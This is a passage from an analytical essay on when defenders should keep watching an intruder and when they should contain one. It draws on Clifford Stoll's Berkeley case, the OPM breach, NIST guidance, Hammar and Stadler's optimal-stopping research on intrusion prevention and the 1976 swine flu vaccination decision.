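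Stoll argues that the obvious response, fixing the bug and changing the passwords, would have achieved little. Changing every password on the laboratory's hundreds of networked computers was close to impossible, and the intruder might have left hidden programs behind. He could also have reached MILNET, the unclassified American military network, by other routes, and the laboratory would no longer have seen what he did there.

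Some of what the watchers recorded supports this argument. The intruder created a privileged account on an obscure gateway computer and didn't use it for six months. He also hid programs among a system's own software and used them almost a year later to become system manager again, although somebody had patched the original hole by then. Anyone making a quick repair in the first week could easily have missed tricks like these.

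The intruder was also looking out for watchers. He checked who was logged on, left quickly if he saw a system manager, and searched electronic mail for mentions of himself. A monitoring program on the computer he was attacking might have alerted him, so the watchers put their recorders on the lines outside it, where even someone with full privileges could not detect them. They discussed the case by telephone and planted a few false emails that made him feel safer.

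The staff could also intervene. Whenever anyone used a stolen account name, an alarm dialled the operator's pager, and the operator could follow the session live. If the intruder began deleting files, the operator could disconnect him or disable the command. If he seemed to be entering a sensitive computer or copying a sensitive file, the operator could add noise to the line. This partly contained him without warning him, because the noise looked like an ordinary network fault. Stoll says that after a 4:00 a.m. alarm he would be out of bed, logged in and talking to the FBI by 4:02.

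Tracing the intruder took much longer than the staff expected. The first trail led through a commercial data network to the modems of a defence contractor in Virginia. The contractor's telephone bills listed hundreds of short calls across the United States and showed that the attacks had started many months before Berkeley noticed them. When the contractor tightened access to its modems, the intruder returned to Berkeley over other links. These led to universities in Bremen and Karlsruhe and to a public modem in another German city.

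The intruder's visits were too short for technicians to trace the call to a single telephone. The laboratory therefore wrote fake memos about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme, and left them on an obscure computer. He found them and spent more than an hour reading, long enough to complete the trace. A few months later, somebody in the United States wrote to a secretary the staff had invented for the files and asked for classified information. Stoll and his colleagues concluded they were witnessing attempted espionage.

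### Harm to other people's computers

Over ten months, the laboratory's staff watched the intruder attack about 450 computers and enter more than 30. The laboratory risked little because it did no classified research, but it lost staff and computing time. Stoll puts the intruder's liability under California law, including the cost of tracking him, at more than $100,000. The most serious danger was to people outside the laboratory. Before anybody detected him, the intruder had entered a computer that controlled a medical experiment in real time, and Stoll thinks he could have severely injured a patient. He also found unclassified abstracts of US Army plans for nuclear, biological and chemical warfare in central Europe.

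Stoll asks whether staying open made the laboratory a party to the attacks elsewhere and legally responsible for the damage, but does not answer. Most of the operators whom the laboratory or the authorities warned shut the intruder out immediately, though a few left their systems open to help with the trace. Stoll also concedes that not everyone regards tracing and prosecuting intruders as a service to neighbouring sites.

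He would have attacked many of the same computers even if the laboratory had expelled him, so counting them all overstates the harm from watching. When the contractor in Virginia shut him out, he found another route before the investigation ended. Expelling him from Berkeley would have deprived him of a convenient way station, but nobody knows how many of the 30 break-ins it would have prevented. Watching also let the laboratory warn the sites under attack, few of which would have noticed by themselves. Despite hundreds of attempted logins, only five sites contacted the laboratory on their own initiative.

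Watching the intruder probably did outsiders more good than harm, though the evidence comes from the person who did the watching. It also helped that the laboratory could interrupt a session within moments. Without that ability, the laboratory, which had little to lose itself, would have been putting mainly other people's computers at risk.

It is less clear how long the staff needed to keep watching. They learned within days how the intruder gained his privileges, and within a few weeks they saw him exploring the networks beyond Berkeley. They spent much of the remaining time finding out who he was, which seems more useful to the police than to a laboratory that wants to regain control of its computers. Even after a year, the laboratory could not be sure it had closed every way in. To be certain, it would have had to rebuild every system from its source code, change all the passwords overnight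 and recertify more than a thousand users, which was impractical. The staff settled for expiring passwords, deleting old accounts and continuing to monitor the lines.

After the traces succeeded, the FBI assured them that the intruder would not try to enter again, which gave them better grounds for confidence. Identifying him was therefore a form of containment, because police can stop an intruder even if he still has a hidden account that technicians can't close because nobody has found it.

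### The second intruder at the personnel office

OPM had far more to lose than Berkeley. It held the background investigations used to decide who may handle American secrets, including details of applicants' mental health, drug use and debts. The fullest account of what went wrong is *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff, which Krebs on Security (2016) summarises. On 20 March 2014 US-CERT, the federal government's computer emergency team, told OPM that data was leaving its network. OPM decided to monitor the intruder, whom the committee calls X1, to gather counterintelligence, and believed it had X1 cornered.

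For two months OPM worked with the FBI, the National Security Agency and others to understand how X1 moved around. Then X1 came close to the background investigations and installed keyloggers, which record everything a person types, including passwords, on the workstations of several database administrators. X1 might soon have been able to log in as one of them. This prompted the expulsion, because the risk now was leaving X1 in too long. CBS News reports that Jeff Wagner, OPM's director of information security operations, told investigators that "the risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone".

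Officials called the operation the Big Bang. Over a three-day weekend, they planned to reset the administrators' accounts, replace the user accounts X1 had compromised, and take the affected machines offline. It made sense to do all this at once because an intruder who loses one account at a time can use the remaining ones to create new ways in.

The Big Bang removed X1. But on 7 May, while OPM was watching X1, another intruder, whom the committee calls X2, had logged in with the credentials of a contractor that carried out background investigations, installed malicious software and created a back door. The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) and main report give the following sequence.

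| Date | X1, under observation | X2, unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2014 | OPM learns of the intrusion and begins to watch | |
| 7 May | Still under observation | Gains a foothold with a contractor's credentials |
| 27 May | OPM expels X1 | Stays in the network |
| June | | Connects to sensitive servers and probably reaches the mainframe |
| July and August | | Copies the background investigations |
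| December | | Copies the personnel records |
| 26 March 2015 | | Copies fingerprint data on or around this date |
| 15 April 2015 | | OPM finds the first sign of X2 |

X2 was therefore in the network unnoticed for 20 days before the Big Bang and 323 days after it. The ODNI's *Cyber Aware Case Study*, a summary by the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, reports the loss of background investigations on 21.5 million people, personnel files on 4.2 million and fingerprints of 5.6 million.

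This harm was irreversible, since OPM could not take the copies back and people cannot change their fingerprints. Krebs on Security also recounts a *Washington Post* report that the CIA withdrew some officers from the US embassy in Beijing. The CIA did its own background checks, so anybody with OPM's files could look for CIA officers by checking which embassy staff were missing from them.

Even these figures may understate the loss. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that OPM had logged so little activity on its network that, according to the committee's staff, the country will never know for certain which documents the attackers took. The earliest trace investigators found of an adversary dates from July 2012, almost two years before OPM began watching any intruder.

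### Whether expelling X1 sooner would have helped

Expelling X1 in March or April would probably not have kept X2 out, although the sequence of events makes waiting look like a mistake. X2 could probably still have used the contractor's credentials to get in on 7 May, because OPM did not yet require a second proof of identity for remote logins. The committee concluded that this requirement, long compulsory for federal agencies, would have shut X2 out. OPM might even have been less alert in May if it had already declared its network clean in April.

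Waiting did have a drawback that OPM could have avoided. While OPM was responding to the warning and monitoring X1, the intruder copied documents about the systems that held the background investigations. One person who worked on the response told the committee that the documents would make an attacker more familiar with how the systems fitted together, and that some might have contained the names of accounts and machines. The committee also found that the intrusions by X1 and X2 were probably connected and possibly coordinated. If X1 passed the documents to X2, OPM's decision to watch X1 helped X2, though no one has shown how much.

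Berkeley's operators could have dealt with such a moment differently, because they watched each session as it happened and could spoil the copying of a sensitive file by making the line noisy. OPM waited for a sign that X1 was about to reach the databases, then removed X1 altogether. That threshold was sensible for protecting the databases from X1, but it did not protect the manuals, and nothing X2 did could have triggered it because nobody was watching X2.

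Beth Cobert, OPM's acting director when the committee's report came out, replied in *Report on Cyber Intrusions at OPM* (Cobert, 2016). She disagreed with many aspects of the committee's report and said that it did not fully reflect where the agency now stood. She listed improvements since the intrusions, including stronger identity checks at login and continuous monitoring, and said that OPM was still rebuilding its application system for background investigations. These changes show that OPM accepted the need for better controls, but they have no bearing on whether it should have expelled X1 sooner, and Cobert did not use the reply to defend the decision to watch.

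The committee's Democrats disagreed with the Republican report, but they didn't object to the watching either. In the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016), Elijah Cummings, their senior member, complained that the Republicans had neglected the role of contractors. The attackers had used a contractor's credentials to disguise their first movements, and the government set inadequate security requirements for the companies that held its data. Cummings also defended Donna Seymour, the former chief information officer, whose resignation the committee's chairman had demanded at least five times. The Democrats said the agency caught the attackers with tools Seymour had introduced, and that nobody else, including the intelligence agencies, had detected them.

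This claim has some support for X2, and fits it better than X1, which OPM had learned of from outside. FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015) describes an official chronology in which OPM did not know it had a problem until 15 April 2015, when it used a decryption tool introduced in December 2014 to spot odd encrypted traffic. US-CERT then loaded details of that traffic into the government's intrusion-detection system and found the threat to the personnel records two days later. By 23 April it had found signs of the December theft in old records of network traffic.

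So some of the evidence already existed, but nobody had known what to look for until the new tool flagged the traffic. OPM then installed another security product on 13,000 machines. Stuart McClure, president of the company that made it, told Dark Reading that it found more than 2,000 pieces of malicious software and two different Chinese groups. McClure had a product to sell, but his account still differs sharply from what OPM had seen a year earlier. In May 2014 the staff could see one intruder in detail and wrongly assumed they could see the rest of the network too.

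### How many ways in

A small calculation shows when watching makes an expulsion more likely to work. Suppose that an expulsion succeeds only if the operator has found every way in, and that the operator has found each one with probability v, independently of the others. If the intruder has k ways in, the chance of success is

vᵏ.

With two ways in and a 70% chance of having found each, expelling the intruder today works 49% of the time. Suppose a month of watching raises the chance of having found each way in to 90%. If the intruder adds none in that month, the chance of success rises to 81%. If the intruder adds three, it is 59%, and with five it is 48%, slightly worse than acting at once. Watching is therefore worthwhile only if the operator finds openings faster than the intruder makes them, and if the higher chance of success outweighs the harm done during the month.

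Warning the intruder can lower the chance of success in two ways. An intruder who loses one account may create others, which raises k, or may switch to quieter methods, which lowers v. CISA's joint advisory therefore lists hasty password resets and server blocks among the common mistakes. Berkeley's experience partly supports this advice. When the contractor tightened its modem security, the intruder took another route and the watchers had to begin a new trace. But dozens of sites rejected him, and he neither gave up nor became noticeably more careful, so an intruder who is blocked does not always conclude that he is being tracked.

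The assumption of independence overstates OPM's chances. Watching X1 for longer would have revealed more of X1's accounts and tools, but X2 had entered with a contractor's valid credentials. The value of v for that entry point was close to zero, and another month spent on X1 would hardly have raised it. An expulsion that depended on finding both intruders would almost certainly have failed, however thoroughly the staff dealt with X1.

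The same weakness limits how much a quiet network can reassure an operator after an expulsion. Suppose OPM had put the chance of another foothold at 30% on the day after the Big Bang. A month without alarms should lower that estimate to about 4% if its monitoring had a 90% chance of revealing a foothold in that time, but only to about 28% if the chance was 10%. These figures are invented, but OPM's poor logs and its eleven-month failure to notice X2 suggest that its monitoring was much closer to the second case.

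OPM could have estimated its chance of noticing an intruder before treating the lack of a detected one as evidence that there was none. One way is to hire someone to break in and see whether the monitoring staff notice. Berkeley did something similar after its intruder had gone, when it hired a summer student to probe its systems. The student found several holes that the staff had missed despite a year spent studying an intruder.

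### Advice against haste and against delay

The warning against early action and NIST's warning that deliberate delay is dangerous address different mistakes, though they seem to conflict. CISA's advisory warns against closing one opening and leaving the others, while NIST warns against leaving an intruder free to gain more access. OPM had both problems, because X1 copied documents during the delay and X2 survived the expulsion.

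Revision 2 of NIST's incident handling guide, from August 2012, was current when OPM began to watch X1. It discusses delaying containment in connection with a sandbox, and warns that delay could create liability as well as give the intruder further access. Stoll had raised the same worry about liability in 1988. Berkeley and OPM both watched their intruders on working systems rather than in a sandbox, though Berkeley's operators could limit what theirs did.

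Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), keeps the sandbox and the warning about further access. Its passage on delayed containment omits the sentence about liability and tells responders to discuss the strategy's feasibility with their legal department before using it. That is reasonable for a guide meant for organisations in many sectors, but a reader who sees only the new passage could miss why lawyers need to be involved. The legal exposure remains, and it is greatest for an operator in Berkeley's position, whose machines an intruder is using to attack other people's.

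Nelson and colleagues also explain that in 2012 most incidents were narrow and well defined, and responders usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months because incidents are broader and more complex. This strengthens both warnings. An intruder who has spread widely is harder to remove in one attempt, so responders gain more by finding every foothold first, but each extra week also lets such an intruder do more. They add that the signs of an incident may be more obvious later on, when its impact may be much larger.

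Revision 3 suggests setting criteria for containment in advance, which can make the decision easier and faster during an incident. An operator who plans to watch an intruder would need criteria that cover more than the intruder's next move. OPM's trigger was X1's approach to the databases. OPM could also have set a deadline for checking every remote login, including contractors' logins, and planned to contain X1 and treat the whole network as suspect if the checks were not finished by then. The deadline might have fallen before or after 7 May, so the checks would not necessarily have caught X2, but they would have forced staff to look beyond the intruder they already knew about.

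The most relevant advice for OPM is in a different part of revision 3, on estimating the size of an incident. Nelson and colleagues tell responders to look for signs of compromise on other potential targets as well as on the machines they know the attacker has reached. If responders skip this search or do it superficially, the incident may continue elsewhere indefinitely without their knowledge. OPM watched X1 for 68 days, and during the last 20, such a search could have found X2.

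## A simulated network: computing when to block an intruder

OPM's staff used their judgement to decide when to expel the intruder they were watching. Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, have tried to calculate when to act instead. In studies since 2021, they built a working copy of a company network, ran scripted attacks on it, measured the alerts, and computed how suspicious a defender should be before acting.

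### One intruder and one switch

Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, began with a defender who can only choose when to block a company's public gateway, which customers and the attacker both use to reach its servers. At each 30-second time step, the defender either continues, which leaves the gateway open, or stops, which blocks all outside traffic, ending both the service and any intrusion.

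The intrusion has a 20% probability of starting at each step. The defender never sees whether an intruder is inside. It sees only the number of severe alerts, milder warnings and login attempts at each step. Customers also set off alerts, so the counts are noisy. The payoffs are as follows.

| Defender's choice | No intrusion | Intrusion under way |
|---|---|---|
| Continue for one step | +10 | −90 |
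| Stop | −100 | +100 |

In this model, "continue" means keep watching and "stop" means contain the intruder. Stopping always works, however late it comes, so delay matters only because harm adds up while the intruder is inside.

### Updating the belief

The defender's belief, b, is the probability that an intrusion is under way, given all the counts so far. The defender updates it at each step in two stages. The first allows for an intrusion that has just begun. If intrusions start with probability p per step, the belief rises to

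b̂ = b + (1 − b)p.

The second takes account of the new counts, o. If f₁(o) is the probability of such counts during an intrusion and f₀(o) their probability otherwise, Bayes' rule gives

new b = b̂f₁(o) / [b̂f₁(o) + (1 − b̂)f₀(o)].

The second stage is easier to follow in odds. A belief of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. An alert that is three times as likely during an intrusion as at other times multiplies the odds by three, to 3 to 9, which is 25%. A second such alert makes them 9 to 9, or 50%, and a third makes them 27 to 9, or 75%. The table also shows how the belief changes if new intrusions can start, and if each alert is weaker evidence than the defender assumed.

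| Alerts so far | Belief, each alert 3 times likelier | The same, with a 1% chance per step of a new intrusion | Belief, each alert 1.5 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 50% | 53% | 20% |
| 3 | 75% | 78% | 27% |

A quiet step, one without an alert, is also evidence, but usually weaker. Suppose the alert occurs in 30% of steps during an intrusion and 10% of other steps. Each quiet step then multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. After the third alert, a quiet step lowers the belief only from 75% to 70%, and it takes more than four quiet steps to cancel one alert.

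Multiplying the odds like this assumes that the alerts are independent once we know whether an intruder is present. If a single badly configured firewall rule would have produced all three, they count as no more evidence than one alert, and the belief should stay at 25%.

### Why the best policy is a threshold

Hammar and Stadler solved a small version of the problem exactly. The defender sees between 0 and 4 alerts per step when there is no intrusion and between 0 and 5 during one, with every number in each range equally likely. The best policy is to block the gateway as soon as the defender's belief that an intrusion is under way reaches 0.357.

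We can recover this number by comparing stopping now with waiting exactly one more step. If there is no intrusion, waiting earns 10 for the service. There is also a 20% chance that an intrusion starts meanwhile, which turns a loss of 100 from stopping into a gain of 100 and so adds 40 on average. If an intrusion is already under way, waiting loses 90. Waiting is therefore better when

50(1 − b) > 90b,

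which holds when b is below 50/140, or 0.357. This is the earlier rule for two irreversible costs, (1 − p)K > pH, with K = 50 and H = 90.

This calculation does not use the alerts. A defender whose belief is 0.357 would stop after the next step whatever the alert count, and so has no reason to wait for it. With intrusions this frequent, the defender should block the gateway after three steps even if every count has been ordinary.

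Most of K also arises because the defender does far better by blocking the gateway just after an intrusion begins than just before. This is odd, since a real operator has no reason to want an intruder. The same researchers' next study drops the penalty for stopping early, so a defender who stops too soon loses only the service, but it still rewards the defender for catching an intruder.

The proof that a threshold is best does not depend on the particular numbers. Any fixed plan, such as "stop after two more alerts", has one average payoff if there is an intrusion and another if there is not, so its expected payoff plotted against the belief is a straight line. The best payoff at each belief is the highest of these lines, so plotting it gives a curve that bends upwards. The line for stopping at once never rises above this curve and can touch it only along a single unbroken stretch, so the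 beliefs at which stopping is best form one interval.

This interval extends to a belief of 1, or certainty. At that belief, stopping earns 100, while waiting first loses 90 and can then earn at most 100, so stopping is better. The defender should therefore stop at every belief at or above some threshold and continue at every belief below it.

### Wald, Page and Shiryaev

Statisticians worked out most of this decades before anybody had a firewall. In *Sequential Analysis* (1947), Abraham Wald considered how to choose between two explanations while the data are still coming in. His test multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the observations so far,

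Λₙ = [f₁(o₁)/f₀(o₁)] × … × [f₁(oₙ)/f₀(oₙ)],

and continues until the product leaves a fixed range. If α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β the acceptable chance of a miss, the test declares danger when Λₙ reaches about (1 − β)/α and declares the system harmless when it falls to about β/(1 − α). For the fallible signal in the server example, α is 0.1 and β is 0.2, so these limits are 8 and 0.22. With the alerts described above, two in a row would be enough to declare danger, and six quiet steps enough to declare the system harmless.

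Wald's test suits a system that is either dangerous or harmless from the start. An intruder may arrive tomorrow, so a verdict of harmless can't be final. E. S. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, of 1954 deals with this by never closing the case. It adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios but never lets the sum fall below zero:

Wₙ = max{0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln[f₁(oₙ)/f₀(oₙ)]}.

The alarm sounds when W passes a set level. Without the floor at zero, W would fall so far during a quiet year that a real attack would take a long time to raise it to that level. In the running example, each alert adds 1.10 and each quiet step subtracts 0.25, so three alerts in a row would take W past a level of 3. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) traces the field back to industrial quality control, which Page worked on.

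A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms and slower detection. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts that Page measured false alarms by the average time until one occurs, and detection speed by the average delay when the change is present from the start. In 1971, Gary Lorden made the delay measure stricter by assuming the worst possible moment for the change and the worst possible earlier observations. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) notes that CUSUM is optimal for Lorden's problem, which requires no estimate of when the change is likely to come.

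Albert Shiryaev's version of 1963 does use such an estimate. If the change comes at a random time Γ and the alarm at time τ, the aim is to minimise

the average of max(τ − Γ, 0), subject to P(τ < Γ) ≤ α.

The first expression is the detection delay and the second limits the chance of a false alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives the solution, which is to sound the alarm when the probability that the change has already happened, given the observations, reaches a threshold. This probability is the same belief that Hammar and Stadler's defender tracks. If the probabilities are right, a defender who acts only when this belief is at least 75% will be wrong at most a quarter of the time.

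A defender who doesn't know how often intrusions start can adapt Shiryaev's rule. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) describes the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, which comes from setting the arrival rate in Shiryaev's formula to zero.

None of these methods can detect quickly an intruder who looks like a customer. *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection* (2025) explains that, when false alarms must be rare, CUSUM's worst-case delay is inversely proportional to the average evidence per observation,

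D = Σ f₁(o) ln[f₁(o)/f₀(o)],

where the sum runs over all possible observations. An intruder who sets off the alert in 30% of steps, against 10% in normal times, supplies 0.154 of evidence per step. One who sets it off in only 15% of steps supplies 0.012, so the same alarm level takes roughly twelve times as long to reach. A defender can shorten the delay by lowering the level, at the price of more false alarms, or by finding a better sensor.

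### Three measures, three thresholds

Most operators have more than one way to contain a system. In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2022) gave the defender three measures to take in a fixed order. The first revokes all user certificates and recovers stolen accounts, the second blocks internet addresses that the intrusion-detection system has flagged, and the third blocks the gateway. The first two are partial containment, since most customers can keep using the network.

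Each measure has its own threshold on the belief, and the thresholds never decrease from one measure to the next. With invented thresholds of 20%, 45% and 70%, each of the three alerts in the earlier example would trigger one measure. The defender would revoke certificates when the belief reached 25%, block addresses at 50% and close the gateway at 75%.

The order of the thresholds reflects how much service the defender would lose if a measure proved unnecessary. The first measure reduces service by only one step and brings the defender a step closer to full containment if the suspicion proves right, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. The last measure ends the service altogether, so the defender should take it only on strong evidence.

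Hammar and Stadler's proof for several measures also requires, roughly, that higher alert counts always point more strongly to an intrusion. They judged this reasonable for the alerts they had measured. It would fail if an intruder disabled the sensors, because low counts would then be the suspicious ones. With a single measure, the threshold on the defender's belief would still hold, because the proof for that case doesn't assume which counts are suspicious. But a defender who set the threshold on the number of alerts instead would miss such an intruder.

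### Training and tests

Hammar and Stadler needed f₀ and f₁ to find the thresholds. They ran 31 network components as software containers on one large server, with automated customers and attackers, and recorded alerts and login attempts over 21,000 steps, about a week of network time. They used these records to build a much faster simulation, in which an intrusion had a 1% chance of starting at each step.

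Their learning algorithm, T-SPSA, starts with random thresholds. It nudges each one slightly up or down at random, plays one simulated episode with the nudged set and another with the opposite nudges, and moves the thresholds towards whichever set did better. The researchers trained a separate policy for each of three attackers over 10,000 episodes. The novice guesses passwords and scans noisily, and one measure is enough to stop it. The experienced attacker scans more quietly, and stopping it takes two measures. The expert doesn't guess passwords, and only closing the gateway stops it.

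They compared the learned policies with three other defenders. The first took a measure whenever an alert occurred. The second followed Snort, a widely used intrusion-detection program, and counted every 100 packets that Snort dropped as one measure. The third was an ideal defender who knew exactly when the intrusion began.

The learned policies prevented nearly every intrusion and rarely used up their measures too early. They scored close to the ideal defender and well above the other two. They did slightly worse on the emulated network than in the simulation. They also did worse against the two quieter attackers, whose alerts mostly overlapped with those of ordinary traffic, and were more likely to act before these attackers had arrived.

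Acting on every alert also did badly in the single-switch study, where it blocked the gateway too early in 80% of episodes. A defender who ignored the alerts and always blocked it at the sixth step, just after the average start of an intrusion, was too early in only 50%.

T-SPSA also beat Shiryaev's rule, which used a single threshold of 0.75, the best value found in a search. This supports using a different threshold for each measure, but it is weak evidence against Shiryaev's rule, which was designed for one alarm, not a series of measures. PPO, a general-purpose learning algorithm, found policies about as good as T-SPSA's but took longer because it had to search all kinds of policies, not only those based on thresholds. A dynamic programming method had not converged when the comparison ended.

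Testing on an emulated network is a strength of this work. Hammar (2024) points out in the doctoral thesis *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* that researchers had validated earlier response systems with guarantees of optimality only analytically or in simulation. Still, each policy faced the same attacker in testing as in training, with alert statistics measured in advance. The results therefore show how well a defender can do when it already knows what an attack looks like.

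Attacks were also unrealistically frequent. An intrusion had a 1% chance of starting at each step, so one began every 50 minutes on average. If each alert is three times as likely during an intrusion as at other times, a defender who initially puts the chance of an intrusion at 1% needs five alerts in quick succession to raise that estimate above 50%. A defender who starts at one in 100,000 needs eleven. Thresholds learned on the simulated network should be corrected for this difference before they are used on a real one.

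### Attackers who adapt

A fixed threshold is safe only while the attacker doesn't know about it. In the CUSUM example, five quiet steps more than cancel one alert. An intruder who sets off an alert no more than once every six steps could therefore stay inside indefinitely without bringing the sum near 3, unless customers set off alerts at the same time. The intruder at Berkeley took similar precautions, logging off whenever he saw a system manager.

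*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) therefore models the problem as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker chooses when to start and stop, and sees every alert and everything the defender has done. The defender still sees only the alerts. The defender has seven measures: revoking certificates, blocking flagged addresses, dropping suspicious traffic in four stages, and closing the gateway. Each measure makes the intrusion more likely to end, so partial containment can now end it without further action.

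The two sides learn by playing against each other. Each repeatedly works out its best reply to the mixture of strategies the other has used so far, until neither can gain much by changing. The defender's best reply to any given attacker is still a series of thresholds. But the strategies the game produced are random. The defender becomes more likely to act as the belief rises, so there is no sharp line that the attacker could stay just below.

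The fixed rules did worse as the attacker learned, while the trained defender improved. Intrusions lasted an average of two steps (60 seconds) against the trained defender and three steps (90 seconds) against Snort. Snort blocked slightly less customer traffic, but also less of the attacker's. Acting on every alert led to the shortest intrusions, but only because it usually used up all seven measures and cut off the customers before any intrusion began.

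In the game, an attacker would prefer to face a defender who is mildly suspicious but still watching. The defender's expected result was worst when it put the chance of an intrusion at about 25%. At lower estimates it makes fewer mistakes, and at higher ones it may close the gateway before the attacker has achieved anything.

Assuming that the attacker sees everything is cautious when the intruder is a human who may be reading the administrators' mail. It is too pessimistic for a software fault or an animal virus, which don't react to being watched, so the simpler model with a random start is a better guide for those cases. For safety reasons, Hammar and Stadler have not tried the strategies on a live network, so they infer from the emulation how the strategies would perform on one.

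### When the alert statistics are wrong

All the calculations so far need f₀ and f₁. The defender can measure both for a familiar attack, but can't measure f₁ for an anomaly that nobody has seen before. If each alert is only 1.5 times as likely under an intrusion, instead of three times, three alerts justify a belief of 27%, not 75% (see the last column of the belief table). A defender that assumed the higher ratio and used a threshold of 50% would shut down a network that it should have kept watching.

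*Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017. Researchers first took it for a version of Petya, a program that encrypts files for ransom, and many organisations responded as they would to ransomware. Its real purpose was destruction, and the mistake delayed effective responses.

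The defender starts with several candidate models of the network and the attacker, and assigns each a probability. After every step, it raises the probability of the models that predicted the alerts well and lowers the others. It then draws one model at random according to the updated probabilities and plans a few steps ahead as if that model were true. It therefore updates its beliefs about both the current intruder and what intruders look like in general.

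One of their tests shows why this is needed. At first, 5% of customers' traffic triggers high-priority alerts and 10% triggers medium-priority ones, compared with 30% for each in the attacker's traffic. From step 50, customers' traffic triggers alerts at the attacker's old rates, and 80% of the attacker's traffic triggers high-priority alerts. A defender who kept using the old statistics would mistake customers for attackers. The learning defender adapted. On the emulated network, it did better than Snort on several measures, though it still blocked some customers and let some attacks through.

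However, the defender in this test started with both sets of statistics among its candidates and only had to work out which one applied. Hammar and colleagues prove that when no candidate is right, the learning settles on the candidates that fit the observations best. The proof requires that the network stops changing and that anything the defender might observe has a probability above zero under at least one candidate. The best fit may still be poor, and in their simulations the defender's losses were larger the further its model was from the truth.

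An operator could meet that requirement by adding a catch-all candidate that allows for almost anything. The calculation would still work when something new appeared, and a rising probability for the catch-all would be a sign that the familiar explanations were failing. But the operator still wouldn't know whether the new thing was dangerous, because the catch-all isn't tied to any particular kind of harm.

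More recent studies have focused on what to do once a response has begun. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) uses a language model to propose response actions from incident logs and selects those that should shorten the recovery. The plan must also complete a stage that preserves forensic evidence. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) also plans for the shortest recovery, and *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) uses a belief based on alerts to decide which component to repair first. All three help an operator choose response actions, but not decide how long to keep watching an anomaly that may be harmless.

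An operator without statistics can still calculate how strong the evidence must be to justify containment. In the server example with 90% leverage, the probability of danger starts at 10% and the threshold for containing is about 29%, so the evidence must multiply the odds of danger by 3.6. Three independent alerts are enough if each is at least 1.53 times as likely when there is danger as when there isn't. As with the probability of danger, the engineers only have to agree on whether the true ratio is above or below that figure. If they can't, more alerts of the same kind won't settle the matter until someone finds out what causes them.

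## Swine influenza in 1976: acting against a virus that did not spread

American health officials in 1976 had far less data than a defender who can count alerts every 30 seconds. Experts had good records of only three influenza pandemics, those of 1918, 1957 and 1968. When a new strain appeared at an army camp that winter, the government decided within weeks to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but more than 40 million people had received the injection by December, when officials suspended the programme because the vaccine seemed to be causing a rare paralysis.

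In this case, containing means vaccinating people, and watching means testing flu patients for the new virus. Because a vaccine can be stored but an injection cannot be undone, several scientists wanted the government to make the vaccine at once and inject it only if the virus spread.

### Thirteen cases at Fort Dix

In January 1976, about 19,000 people were at Fort Dix, New Jersey, about a third of them recruits (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006, *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*). Many fell ill, and one recruit died after leaving his sickbed for a night march. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), which the next health secretary commissioned, gives the fullest account of what followed. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in samples from four men, including the one who had died.

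Nobody since the 1920s had reported the virus in so many people who had not been near pigs. Few people under 50 were likely to have antibodies to it. Its surface proteins differed from those of the flu then circulating, and leading experts assumed that such a change always led to a pandemic. They also linked the virus to that of 1918, which had killed about 500,000 Americans. But the virus had been mild when people last caught it, and doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed flu.

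By 10 March investigators had confirmed 13 cases, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. (*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) puts the number at more than 200.) All of these infections were at Fort Dix. Civilians nearby had only the ordinary Victoria strain, and the World Health Organization knew of no cases abroad. But because the flu season was ending, the lack of cases elsewhere might mean that the virus had died out, or that it was spreading without symptoms and would return in the autumn.

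### A probability of "unknown"

CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met on 10 March. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who had just predicted a pandemic in the *New York Times*, thought one very likely. Nobody gave a number at the meeting, because the members regarded such figures as personal judgement, not science. Neustadt and Fineberg learned these estimates only in later interviews.

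The warnings became more certain as they passed up through the government. David Sencer, CDC's director, wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, an official answered "Unknown". Mathews then told the budget director that, according to projections, the virus would kill a million Americans that year. He was treating both the spread of the virus and its severity as certain. An adviser who saw a 2% chance of a pandemic, and a 2% chance that a pandemic would be as severe as the one in 1918, would have put the chance of both at one in 2,500.

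Mathews reasoned that an "unknown" probability must be above zero, and that this was enough to justify action. He thought no politician could tell voters after a disaster that the government had done nothing because the risk was only 2% or 5%. His reasoning was close to the rule of minimising the worst possible loss. President Gerald Ford also asked for the probability, but his assistant secretary for health, Theodore Cooper, would not give one, except once, when he offered "one to 99". On 24 March, after a panel of scientists raised no objection, Ford announced that he wanted enough vaccine for every American.

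### Eggs, bottles and insurers

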